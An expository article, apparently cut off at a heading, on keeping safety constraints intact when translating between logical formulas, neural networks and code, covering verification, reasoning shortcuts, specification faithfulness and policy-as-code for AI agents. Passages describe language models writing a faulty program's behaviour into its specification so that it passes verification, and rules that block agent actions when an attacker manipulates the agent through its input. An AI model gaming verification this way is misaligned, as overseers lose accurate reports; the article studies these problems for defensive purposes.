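# Preserving goals and constraints in translation between logical rules, neural networks and program code

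## The three representations and what it means to preserve a goal

A neuro-symbolic, or hybrid, AI system combines neural networks, which engineers train on examples, with logical rules or program code, which people usually write by hand. In a self-driving car, a network may process the camera image while a traffic rule determines whether the car may proceed. Combining the two is attractive because they have different weaknesses. Neural networks do well on images and other high-dimensional data, as Fenske, Schellhorn and colleagues note in *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape*, but they are opaque, need a lot of data and become unreliable when the data change. Symbolic methods are easier to interpret and need less data, but they cannot learn from raw observations at scale.

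A system that combines logical rules, neural networks and program code represents its goals and constraints in more than one form. A constraint is a condition that the system's outputs or behaviour must never violate. A specification states a goal or constraint in a formal language with exact truth conditions. When an engineer translates a constraint from a formula into a network, or from a network into code, the constraint has to stay the same in at least one of several senses.

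The example used throughout is the requirement to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. It comes from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to discuss BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images labelled with the correct driving action.

### The requirement as a formula

Propositional logic builds sentences from atoms, which are statements that can be true or false, and connectives such as "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Let P stand for "there is a pedestrian", R for "there is a red light" and S for "the car stops". The requirement becomes (P ∨ R) → S.

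An interpretation assigns true or false to every atom, and a *model* of a formula is an interpretation that makes the formula true. (This is unrelated to a machine-learning model.) Three atoms allow eight interpretations. The formula rules out the three in which the car keeps going despite a pedestrian, a red light or both, which leaves five models. In one of the five, the car stops even though there is no pedestrian or red light, so a car that never moves satisfies the rule. Marconato and colleagues use the stronger formula (P ∨ R) ↔ S, "stop if and only if", which has four models and requires the car to drive when there is no pedestrian or red light. The English sentence doesn't make clear which formula its author meant.

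A set of formulas is a knowledge base, and its models are the interpretations that make all of its formulas true. One knowledge base entails another if every model of the first is also a model of the second. The two-way rule entails "if there is a red light, stop". It does not entail "if the car has stopped, there is a red light", since the car may have stopped for a pedestrian. Anyone who knows the notation can follow this reasoning, and a computer can check it. But nothing in the formula connects R to actual traffic lights. Fenske and colleagues similarly describe a symbol as only a name with declared input and output types until someone attaches it to a concrete network or procedure.

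### The requirement as code

The same rule takes two lines of Python:

```
def must_stop(pedestrian, red_light):
    return pedestrian or red_light
```

A programmer can read this function, run it and test it on all four combinations of inputs. If someone typed `and` instead of `or`, two of the four tests would fail. Real control software has memory and many more inputs, so exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible and programmers test selected cases or use formal proof instead. Code also specifies things that the formula leaves open, such as the order of steps and what happens when a sensor returns nothing. But it shares the formula's main limitation, which is that the values `pedestrian` and `red_light` have to come from somewhere else.

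### The requirement as a network's behaviour

Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent repeatedly changes every weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. During training, the network learns embeddings, which represent objects, words, relations or concepts as vectors or regions in a space of numbers.

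If engineers train a network to map images directly to actions, the constraint has no particular location in the network and appears only as a pattern in the outputs, where images with pedestrians or red lights lead to "stop". Marconato and colleagues study a more structured design, in which a network called the concept extractor estimates the probability of each concept and a separate inference layer applies the rule. In their example, the extractor gives a red light probability 0.9 and a pedestrian probability 0.2. If the layer treats the two as independent and applies the rule exactly, the probability of "stop" is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92. This design makes the rule readable again, but the meaning of its symbols still depends on learned weights.

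An engineer learns very little about the rule from reading those weights. Testing the network on labelled images helps but covers only finitely many cases. The alternative is a verifier, a program that either proves a property for every input in a given range or finds a counterexample. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as deciding, for a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for all x. This problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so the time that known exact methods need can grow exponentially with network size.

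Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still called network verification an open problem. That year's scoring gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. When two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce the input that caused it, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, while a proof that none exists is much harder to check. The 2026 contest, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), again compared the tools on scalability and speed.

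Faster verifiers alone would not make it possible to verify the driving rule, because a verifier needs the input condition in terms of pixels, and nobody can write "this image contains a pedestrian" that way. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, observe of a similar rule about stop signs that anyone who could write such a definition would not need machine learning. A verifier can directly check narrower properties, for example that every image within a small distance of a particular photograph still leads to "stop". To check the broader rule, Xie and colleagues propose training a second network to detect stop signs and verifying that whenever it outputs "yes", the driving network brakes. How well this proof covers real stop signs depends on how accurately the second network detects them.

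### Why engineers translate

A formula supports exact reasoning but cannot process images. A network can process images, but checking it takes a lot of computation and is sometimes not well defined. Code runs on ordinary machines and can be tested with standard methods. Engineers therefore build constraints into networks to influence what training produces, and translate learned behaviour into rules or code so that people and verification tools can examine it.

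A goal's meaning can change each time it is translated from one representation to another. Cordeiro and colleagues break the safety proof for a hybrid program into three steps. The first shows that the network has some property stated over vectors. The second shows that this property still has the intended meaning once other code has converted real inputs into vectors and output vectors back into decisions. The third shows that a component with that meaning makes the whole program safe. Verifiers supply only the first step. Cordeiro and colleagues locate what they call the embedding gap in the second. Suppose a program encodes "no" as 0.0 and "yes" as 1.0. Restricting a verifier to exactly those two values takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs, so engineers usually let each input range over everything between 0 and 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97,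 a value with no meaning in the problem. There is also an implementation gap. Many verifiers model a network using real numbers, but the deployed network uses rounded floating-point arithmetic, and researchers have found inputs that violate a supposedly proven property once rounding is taken into account.

### Four senses of preservation

Here, A is the original and B is its translation. The verdict is the decision to stop or go if A is a driving rule, or the judgement of whether a trip complied if A is an objective over whole trips. "B preserves A" can mean any of the following.

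1. Same verdict on every input: A(x) = B(x) for every input x that the system could receive.
2. Same verdict on typical inputs: if x comes from a stated distribution, A(x) = B(x) with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε.
3. Same best policy: every policy that is best under B is also best under A, where a policy is a mapping from the situations an agent observes to its actions.
4. Same meaning of the symbols: each symbol is true in exactly those situations that contain the thing it names, in B as in A.

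Agreement on every input implies agreement on typical inputs, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose people pushing bicycles at night appear in one frame out of a thousand, and a network misses all of them while getting everything else right. It agrees with the rule on 99.9 per cent of typical frames but breaks the constraint every time such a person is in the road. A random sample of images can support a claim about typical inputs (later work on extracted rules calls the measured agreement fidelity), but a claim about every input requires a proof or an exhaustive check. Xie and colleagues would like to verify networks over realistic inputs only, since counterexamples are often images that no camera would record, but nobody has a precise mathematical description of realistic inputs.

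The best-policy sense is used in reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and training looks for the policy with the highest total or average reward. A translation is optimality-preserving if any policy that is best for the translated goal is also best for the original. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives such a translation from goals in linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of events, to average rewards. It also notes that no such translation exists to discounted rewards, which give later rewards less weight.

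Suppose a reward subtracts one point for every frame in which the car breaks the driving rule. If flawless driving is possible, a policy that maximises this reward drives flawlessly, so it is also best under the rule. But a single bad frame loses only one point under the reward, while under the constraint it makes the whole trip a violation. In fog, where flawless driving may be impossible, even the best policy can change. For example, one policy might break the rule in exactly one frame on every trip, while another breaks it in no frames on nine trips out of ten and in twenty frames on the tenth. The first loses one point per trip on average and the second loses two, so the first scores higher. If the original goal was to maximise the chance of a trip without any violation, the second is better, because it achieves this on 90 per cent of trips and the first never does.

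A system can behave correctly even when its symbols have the wrong meanings. Suppose a concept extractor outputs "red light" whenever a pedestrian or a red light is present, and never outputs "pedestrian". The driving rule requires the car to stop in either case, so the verdict is right on every possible image and the system passes even the strictest test of behaviour. This is called a reasoning shortcut. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports that networks can confuse pedestrians with red lights on BDD-OIA, because both call for stopping in all the training examples. The error becomes harmful when the concepts are reused in a different rule. Marconato and colleagues add an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. Because the extractor never outputs "pedestrian", the new rule lets the car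 drive at pedestrians in an emergency.

Correct symbols do not guarantee correct verdicts either. Even with perfect information about pedestrians and lights, the function with `and` in place of `or` would let the car drive through an empty crossing on red.

### When a network encodes a rule

The four senses compare two representations from outside. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, ask when a network contains a knowledge base. The state of a network is the list of values of all its neurons. Their definition uses the states the network settles into after repeated updating, and in its full form also admits networks that settle into a cycle. An encoding map *i* assigns a set of logical interpretations to each state. An aggregation function, usually union or intersection, combines these sets into one, written M_N for a network N.

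Let M_L be the set of models of a knowledge base L. The network is a *neural model* of L if M_N is not empty and is a subset of M_L. It is a *semantic encoding* of L if M_N also determines what L entails, meaning that for every knowledge base L′, L entails L′ exactly when M_N is a subset of the models of L′. The usual way to prove this is to show that M_N = M_L.

A small network adapted from one of their examples illustrates the definition. Neurons P and R keep their starting values, each 0 or 1. A third neuron, S, receives both with weight 1, has bias −0.5, and outputs 1 when its total is at least zero. So S becomes 1 if P or R is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the order (P, R, S), the stable states are (0,0,0), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,1). With 1 read as true and 0 as false, the union of these states is exactly the set of four models of (P ∨ R) ↔ S, so the network is a semantic encoding of the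 two-way rule. It is only a neural model of the one-way rule (P ∨ R) → S, because it also satisfies the converse and so never settles into the fifth case the rule permits, (0,0,1), in which the car stops on a clear road.

What the network encodes depends on the map, so the map must be fixed beforehand. If 1 is read as false and 0 as true, the same three neurons encode S ↔ (P ∧ R), a car that stops only when a pedestrian and a red light appear together. Odense and d'Avila Garcez show that, with no restriction on the map, a network with a single stable state encodes any knowledge base, because one can declare that the state stands for the models of that knowledge base. D'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, trace this old philosophical problem to John Searle's remark that the wall behind him implements the word processor Wordstar, if the wall is interpreted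 freely enough.

Recent work on interpreting networks has run into the same difficulty. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm aligns perfectly with any deep network if the map between them is unrestricted. Its experiments found near-perfect alignment even in networks with random weights. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result to the arguments of Searle and Hilary Putnam. A claim that a network "contains" a safety rule is therefore worth little unless the person making it also states the map and the limits placed on it. The most common limit, which assigns one neuron to each atom, is strict and fails for rules about unlimited numbers of objects because they would need unlimited neurons, so designers then let some neurons identify the object and others carry the truth value.

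Even a well-chosen map does not guarantee grounding, the fourth sense of preservation, because it links neurons to symbols rather than symbols to things in the world. The three-neuron network would encode the driving rule just as well if a faulty camera system sent its signal for pedestrians to R.

Engineers can set a network's weights by hand and prove that the network encodes a rule, but d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that the rule may disappear as training continues. This is one reason many current methods put the rule into the training itself.

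The work begins before any network exists, when an engineer translates a written requirement into a formal language and checks that its meaning hasn't changed. Engineers can then turn the specification into a training loss or, if the goal concerns events over time, a reward. They can also build it into the network's layers or embeddings. After training, they have to find out whether the network's concepts match the symbols in the rules. Aircraft collision avoidance, where a network replaced a large table of rules, is a demanding test of translation from rules to networks. Translation in the other direction starts with a trained network. Engineers can extract rules or programs that describe the network, or replace a trained policy with a decision tree or program.

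## Writing a requirement in formal language and checking what it says

Even the sentence "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" allows two formulas and doesn't settle which is right. A requirement of realistic length contains dozens of such choices, along with exceptions, thresholds and undefined words. The person or language model translating it has to settle them all. A verifier will not detect a wrong choice, because it checks the program or network only against the formal specification, not against the original sentence.

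Checking what a specification says matters more now that proofs take less work, because failures become more likely to come from the specification than from the proof. Verifying the kernel of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in "LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale", that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. One of these properties is that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. A library could have this property and still compute wrong answers.

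A formal text is faithful if it means exactly what the written requirement means. Let W be the set of behaviours that the written requirement allows and F the set that the formal text allows. The formal text covers every clause if F ⊆ W, since everything it allows then complies with the requirement. It adds nothing if W ⊆ F, since it then never rules out behaviour the author would have accepted. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the first property completeness and the second soundness. If the driving rule's author cared only about safety, the two-way formula adds a ban on stopping when the road is clear. If the author also wanted the car to make progress, the one-way formula leaves out a clause.

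Nobody can compute W, because it exists only in prose and in the author's head. Shashank (2026) concludes in *FCP* that no procedure can show that a formal reading is faithful, but a single concrete behaviour on which it differs from the requirement shows that it isn't. Most available checks are ways of finding such a behaviour.

### From a sentence to a rule that runs

The translator first splits the text into clauses, each with one condition and one consequence, and records which words each clause came from. Shashank's tool, the Formal Context Protocol, stores a verbatim quotation with every requirement and requires a stated reason for any that has no formal counterpart. The translator then chooses predicates, the formal names for the things and conditions that each clause mentions, and writes the formula or code.

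Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, have a language model do this for an in-car assistant. According to one of the written rules, an assistant that switches on the air conditioning must also close every window that is more than 20 per cent open. Laid out line by line, the executable version is:

```
when the assistant calls:   set_air_conditioning
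read:                       get_vehicle_window_positions
for each:                   window_*_position > 20
require:                    open_close_window(<that window>, 0)
```

Suppose the four windows are 25, 100, 0 and 10 per cent open and the assistant proposes to switch on the air conditioning. The program finds two windows open beyond the threshold and sends the proposal back with a list of two missing actions, closing the driver's window and the passenger's. It also simulates the proposed actions before it applies the rule, so it would reject a proposal to switch on the air conditioning and open every window halfway.

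Even this short rule required several choices. "Close" became position 0, "more than 20%" became a strict inequality, and the condition applies to each window separately. The published form also omits the condition that the air conditioning is being switched on, so any call to the air-conditioning tool triggers the rule. Read literally, the rule makes the assistant close the windows even when the driver turns the air conditioning off, unless another part of the program checks the call's argument.

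Another risk is that a ready-made predicate covers cases the writer did not intend. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), language models translated textbook mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check statements and proofs. One textbook statement was that a non-empty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses, with the unstated assumption that all the matrices are invertible. The model's translation included each of the stated conditions and used the standard Lean symbol for the inverse. But Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but lacks the identity, so the formal statement is false.

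Once the formula exists, a compiler or type checker catches misspelt names, missing arguments and values of the wrong kind. A solver can then look for contradictions between rules, if the engineer gives it the right problem. Suppose a second driving rule, X → ¬S, forbids stopping on a railway crossing. Both this rule and the first, (P ∨ R) → S, are satisfied when every atom is false, so a solver that looks for a single model finds nothing wrong. But when R and X are both true, no value of S satisfies both rules. The solver therefore has to check that at least one permitted action remains in every situation the car could meet.

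In Shashank's example, a shop wants a checkout function that follows seven rules. One makes shipping free from $50, and another says that adding items to the cart must never lower the charge. With shipping, a cart worth $49.99 costs $54.98, while a cart worth $50.00 costs $50.00, so no program can follow both rules. Three language models detected the conflict and resolved it differently. Each wrote between 134 and 745 tests for its program. The programs passed all their tests, but every one broke one of the shop's rules. The Formal Context Protocol found the conflicting pair of carts before any code existed. It then produced three questions for the shop: which rule should yield, which amount the $50 threshold applies to, and how to round half a cent.

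### Specifications that the wrong program satisfies

Consistency checks do not reveal a missing clause. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of sorting a list. A specification might require only that the output be in increasing order, so that output[i] ≤ output[j] for all i < j. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two positions to compare, so a verifier will prove the program correct. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input rules out the empty list but not a list of zeros. If the output must also contain the same set of values, a program can still turn [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2]. The specification must also require the output to be a permutation of the input, with every value occurring exactly as often as in the input.

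Experts overlook such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. It required every returned element to occur in both arrays and forbade duplicates. Expert reviewers had rated it as strong, but an empty list satisfies it even when the arrays share elements. The correction replaces the one-way implication with a two-way one, so that a value is in the result if and only if it is in both arrays.

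A specification can also have the right shape and demand the wrong thing. In another example from Amster and colleagues, the function remove_front should delete the first element of an array a and return the rest as c. Its contract, which states what the function may assume and what it must deliver, is:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The language is Dafny, which has a built-in verifier. A Dafny slice stops just before its second index, so a[0..a.Length - 1] contains everything except the last element. The requirement is to remove the first element, so [7, 8, 9] should become [8, 9], but under this contract the result must be [7, 8]. The correct slice is a[1..]. The verifier accepts a program that removes the last element, and a test on a one-element array would not expose the mistake, because removing the first or last element leaves an empty array.

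A specification is vacuous if it holds for a reason unrelated to the requirement, usually because its condition never applies. Shashank found this in the specification of a hardware queue, which said that the sender must not add data while the queue is full. A language model wrote this rule as an assumption about the sender, so the prover never checked what a full queue does when it receives more data. Two of the model's properties then had conditions that could never occur, so any design would have satisfied them.

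Testing a specification on examples can expose many of these errors without a finished program. Lahiri describes a method that uses pairs of an input and a correct output. The specification should accept every correct pair and reject any pair whose output has been altered. If it rejects a correct pair, it contains a constraint that isn't in the requirement. If it accepts an altered pair, it may be missing a constraint, but the altered output may also be correct, because some requirements allow several outputs for the same input.

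In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 164 programming problems, with about 756 correct pairs and 10 incorrect ones per problem. A specification passed if a language model could prove that it accepted all the correct pairs and could not prove that it accepted an incorrect one. The best model tested, from late 2025, wrote passing specifications for 28 per cent of the problems. This figure understates the models' skill at writing specifications, because most of the difficulty lay in the proofs. When the researchers ran the same procedure on specifications that experts had written by hand, the best prover completed the proofs for all the correct pairs for only 30 per cent of them.

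### Translating the specification back into English

Examples help only if somebody knows the right outputs. The tool claimcheck, which Amster and colleagues built, needs only the requirement and the formal text. One language model, which does not see the requirement, describes in plain English what the formal text guarantees. A separate model, the judge, then decides whether this description expresses the same guarantee as the requirement. For remove_front, the description said that the result contains all elements except the last, and the judge pointed out that the requirement concerned the first.

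To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text. Of these, 362 are Dafny contracts for textbook programs. The rest are theorems from a mathematics competition, written in the proof languages Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656). The defective pairs were made by altering one side, for instance by negating a theorem or changing a constant. All 182 defective Dafny pairs pass the verifier. To keep a judge from scoring well just by detecting edits, about a third of all pairs are faithful pairs whose formal text was rewritten without changing its meaning, for instance with a double negation.

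The score is macro recall, the average of the share of faithful pairs the judge accepts and the share of defective pairs it flags. A judge that accepts everything scores 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
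| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck's advantage is 4.2 to 6.0 points over the single model that has the list, which is the fair comparison because claimcheck's judge has the list too. Amster and colleagues attribute this advantage to having the formal text described by a model that hasn't read the requirement and so can only report what the text contains. A model that has just read "sort a list" expects the formal text to describe sorting and is inclined to agree that it does. One of their experiments supports this explanation. When they showed the requirement to the model that writes the description, the share of defects that the judge caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while the judge's acceptance of faithful pairs stayed level or rose.

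Most of claimcheck's advantage comes from fewer false alarms. On Lean it caught fewer defects than the single model with the list, 88.4 per cent against 95.9. When an engineer is translating safety constraints, a missed defect usually does more harm than a false alarm, so running both claimcheck and the direct comparison is safer than relying on claimcheck alone, despite its higher average.

The gain also depends on the judge. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as judge, scores on Lean rose from 54.7 for a single call to 82.2 with the description. With gemini-3.7-flash they rose only from 94.6 to 95.2, slightly less than with the list alone. A weak judge is bad at turning formal notation into English and a strong judge can do it without help, so the extra step helps less as judges improve. However, Amster and colleagues ran this comparison only with the variant whose judge also sees the formal text, so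 hiding that text from a strong judge might still help.

Parts of the benchmark are easy. Plain negations of the original theorem make up 92 per cent of the defective texts in Isabelle and 83 per cent in Rocq. Every item is a single short contract or theorem.

Clark and Katz (2026) had much less success with round trips in *FOL-Proof*. They used small open models to translate formulas into English and back into logic, then checked whether the result was equivalent to the starting formula. On long sentences, this procedure accepted only 0.9 per cent of the correct formulas. A mistake in either translation is enough to reject a correct formula, and back-translation is limited by how well the model reads the formal language.

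### How often formal versions miss the meaning

In Shashank's hardware study, language models wrote 98 formal versions of requirements for four chip components. All 98 were well formed, and 44 (45 per cent) were equivalent to a validated reference. The others differed in timing, conditions or how they resolved contradictions, some of which Shashank had planted in the documents. Anyone relying on these versions would have certified 56 of 244 violated requirements as satisfied.

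The Formal Context Protocol has two models independently formalise each requirement, then uses a solver to search for a behaviour that one version allows and the other forbids. All 45 disagreements it found were real errors. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness. The strictest rules for accepting a requirement without human review let no violation through, but they accepted at most 31 of 104 formal versions on correct designs. A looser rule accepted 64 and let five violations through, four of them because both models had made the same mistake.

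Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between well-formed and faithful text in mathematics. An agent based on the model GPT-5.2 produced Lean text that compiled for 87.2 per cent of 227 university-level statements, but two judge models accepted only 57.7 per cent as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 outputs that compiled but were rejected by the judges, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 as real errors. A model can remove a compiler error by changing what the statement means, and giving the agent the compiler's error messages widened the gap. The share that compiled rose by 49.3 points, while the share accepted as faithful rose by only 27.2.

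Newer models do far better on this material. In one attempt and without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for about 95 per cent of the statements, and GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83.3 per cent from each. It rejected 54 outputs that had compiled, but a closer review by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the latter partly reviewing its own work, found real translation errors in only four of them.

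Zhang and colleagues offer a simple calculation that fits this result. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, f the share of correct ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

If f and m are both 10 per cent, this comes to 79 per cent when 30 per cent of translations are wrong, and to 8 per cent when 1 per cent are wrong. As the translator improves, a rejection from the same judge becomes weaker evidence of an error. Nobody reviewed the accepted outputs of the newer models, so those models' overall error rate is unknown. Textbook theorems are also more precise than most requirements, and these textbooks may have been in both models' training data. The hardware figure, which comes from Claude Sonnet 5.5 in November 2026, is probably the better guide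 to ordinary engineering documents.

When code already exists, specifications written for it often fail to match the requirement. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, built a benchmark of 1,403 C programs, 903 of them faulty. They gave three language models each faulty program and its written requirement, without mentioning the fault. A faithful specification should make verification of a faulty program fail. For each model, tests classified the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. The true share may be higher, because GPT-5.5 wrote many specifications too complex for the tests to classify.

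In the most dangerous cases, 33 for GPT-5.5 and 83 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the faulty program passed verification. Sometimes the specification was too weak to exclude the fault. More often, the model had mistakenly written the program's wrong behaviour into the specification, as GPT-5.5 did in 27 of its 33 cases.

An example with a correct program suggests that copying the code into the specification makes verification easier. The task was to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure that grows step by step, and the program computed 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the specification, and the verifier proved it at once. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the figure step by step, as in the requirement, and the verifier could not complete the proof. A workflow that rewards successful verification therefore favours specifications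 that repeat the code. A safer approach is to have someone write the specification without seeing the program, as in the Formal Context Protocol.

### Sentences with more than one reading

Some of these measurements rely on reference translations, which can also be wrong. FOLIO and MALLS are widely used collections that pair English sentences with translations into first-order logic, which extends propositional logic with "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked parts of both by hand and found errors in 42.5 and 42 per cent of the entries, respectively. Correcting these errors changed language models' measured performance by up to 23 points.

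Clark and Katz cite the same audit for a different finding, that up to 48 per cent of sentences have several legitimate readings. Their example is "Every student read a book", which can mean either of these:

- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y))): each student read some book, not necessarily the same one.
- ∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y))): there is one book that every student read.

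A safety rule such as "every operator must report to a supervisor" has the same ambiguity, and the two versions describe different organisations.

FOL-Proof, Clark and Katz's tool, uses a hand-written grammar of English to generate the possible readings of a sentence. A solver then checks whether the proposed formula is equivalent to one of them. The tool made no mistakes on 2,000 long test sentences, half of them with a deliberately altered formula. The best small language model they used as a judge accepted half of the altered formulas. However, FOL-Proof handles only a limited range of English and abstains on the rest. In one collection of reasoning problems, it certified everything it needed for only 25.5 per cent of the questions, though its answers to those were all correct. It can also accept a grammatical reading that the speaker didn't intend. For example, it accepted "no A is P"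 as a reading of "some A is not P", which few speakers would mean.

Only the person who wrote a requirement can choose between its legitimate readings, and concrete examples make the choice easier than formulas do. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the writer might want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], without any number that occurred twice. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a given output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40 to 84 per cent.

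### Exact rules or learned predicates for vague terms

Words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" cause a different problem, because the author may not have an exact condition in mind. One option is to write exact rules for them anyway. Software engineers often call a set of written rules a policy (not the same as an agent's mapping from situations to actions) and its executable form policy-as-code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates instructions for AI agents into Cedar, an Amazon Web Services language for rules that permit or forbid actions.

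Their program first derives a schema, a list of the available actions and data fields, from the descriptions of the agent's tools. A language model then writes the rules. Deterministic checks look for syntax errors, fields missing from the schema, contradictions and rules that can never apply, while a second model judges whether the rules match the text. The first model revises the rules based on the check results and the second model's judgment. A separate program then applies the finished rules to each of the agent's actions, so it blocks forbidden actions even if an attacker manipulates the agent through its input.

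Under this approach, somebody has to replace each vague term with a condition a program can test. One generated rule is named narrow_query_count, which suggests that an instruction to keep searches of patient records narrow became a limit on the number of searches. This limit is easy to enforce and audit, but it would stop a careful agent that makes many small searches and allow a careless one that makes a single very broad search.

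Mondl and colleagues tested their rules on recorded runs of agents that work with medical records, using an 88-rule document from an earlier study in which 23 of the rules had been coded by hand. In four of the six test conditions, the Cedar rules blocked a higher share of runs than the share that violated the hand-coded rules, which Mondl and colleagues attribute to Cedar's wider coverage. The share blocked was lower in the other two conditions, where agents sent raw web requests instead of using purpose-built tools. On ordinary tasks with no attacker, the Cedar rules blocked between 94 and 100 per cent of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Many of these blocks enforced demands in the document, such as restating the patient's identity and asking for confirmation before every change. A rule set that forbade all changes would have blocked 100 per cent. The study did not measure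 whether agents could still do their work, so it shows that the rules cover a lot but not how much they add. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch the protection off when rules are too strict.

The alternative is to leave the vague term as a question for a learned model and write only the surrounding logic as code. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, do this. One of their test requirements says that a support agent should escalate a conversation when the user has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in any wording. In simplified form the program looks like this:

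```
repeats = sum(ask_model(SAME_REQUEST, turn, earlier_turns)
              for turn in user_turns)
must_escalate = repeats >= 3
```

Python does the counting, and a small language model decides only whether a message repeats an earlier request. Even so, the code settles whether the first request counts as one of the three, which the sentence leaves open.

SCOPE starts with a program that contains the whole requirement as a single question, and improves it in rounds. A strong model traces each wrong verdict to either the wording of a question or the code, and revises the faulty part. Other models then invent cases where the program's verdict is likely to conflict with the written requirement. A teacher model labels these cases without seeing the intended answer, and a case enters the training set only if the label matches that answer. With GPT-5.4-nano answering the questions, the finished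 programs scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on four tasks, compared with 0.38 to 0.60 when the same model received the whole requirement at once. The verdicts were also more stable. On one task, two open models running a SCOPE program changed their answer across five runs on 5 to 7 per cent of the cases, compared with 37 per cent for GPT-5.5 working from the full requirement.

A program can apply the same wrong interpretation of a requirement every time, so its stability is not evidence that it is faithful to the requirement. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that the correctness of their programs depends on the teacher's interpretation of the text and that verifying such programs is an open problem.

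Exact rules work best for facts that a program can look up. Bouchekir and colleagues' in-car assistant succeeded in all three attempts on 70 per cent of the tasks that tested whether it invented information or abilities. In those tasks, the checks could compare its output with earlier tool results. It succeeded in all three attempts on only 40 per cent of the tasks with ambiguous requests, where the code could confirm that the assistant had asked the driver a question, but not whether it should have. Each category had only ten tasks, so the difference is suggestive at most.

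A system can use both approaches, as long as its designers know which guarantees depend on a model's judgement. Shashank's method for agents treats the model's output as an arbitrary input to the surrounding code. If a solver can prove a rule for every possible output, the code enforces the rule whatever the model does. If the proof has to assume that the model behaves correctly, the rule is delegated to the model. The escalation rule is delegated, because it holds only if the model recognises repeated requests. The model's notion of a repeated request may also be wrongly grounded and still give the right verdict on every training example, like the "red light" output that fired for pedestrians.

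## Turning a logical constraint into a training loss

A faithful specification has no effect on a neural network by itself. Gradient descent needs a number that changes a little when the weights change a little, but a formula is either true or false. Suppose an engineer used the driving rule directly as a loss, with the value 1 when the network breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. A tiny change in the weights would almost never change the loss, so the gradient would be zero nearly everywhere and gradient descent would not update the weights.

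A differentiable logic instead gives every formula a value on a continuous scale. It takes the network's outputs, which are already numbers, and replaces "and", "or", "not" and "if" with arithmetic operations. The result measures how far the network is from satisfying the specification, and gradient descent can reduce that distance. Two logics under which exactly the same formulas are true can still change a network's weights in different directions, because the updates depend on the slopes of the operations. A loss encourages a network to satisfy a constraint but doesn't guarantee it, unlike a layer that enforces the constraint by design, so someone still has to check the trained network.

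### The training objective

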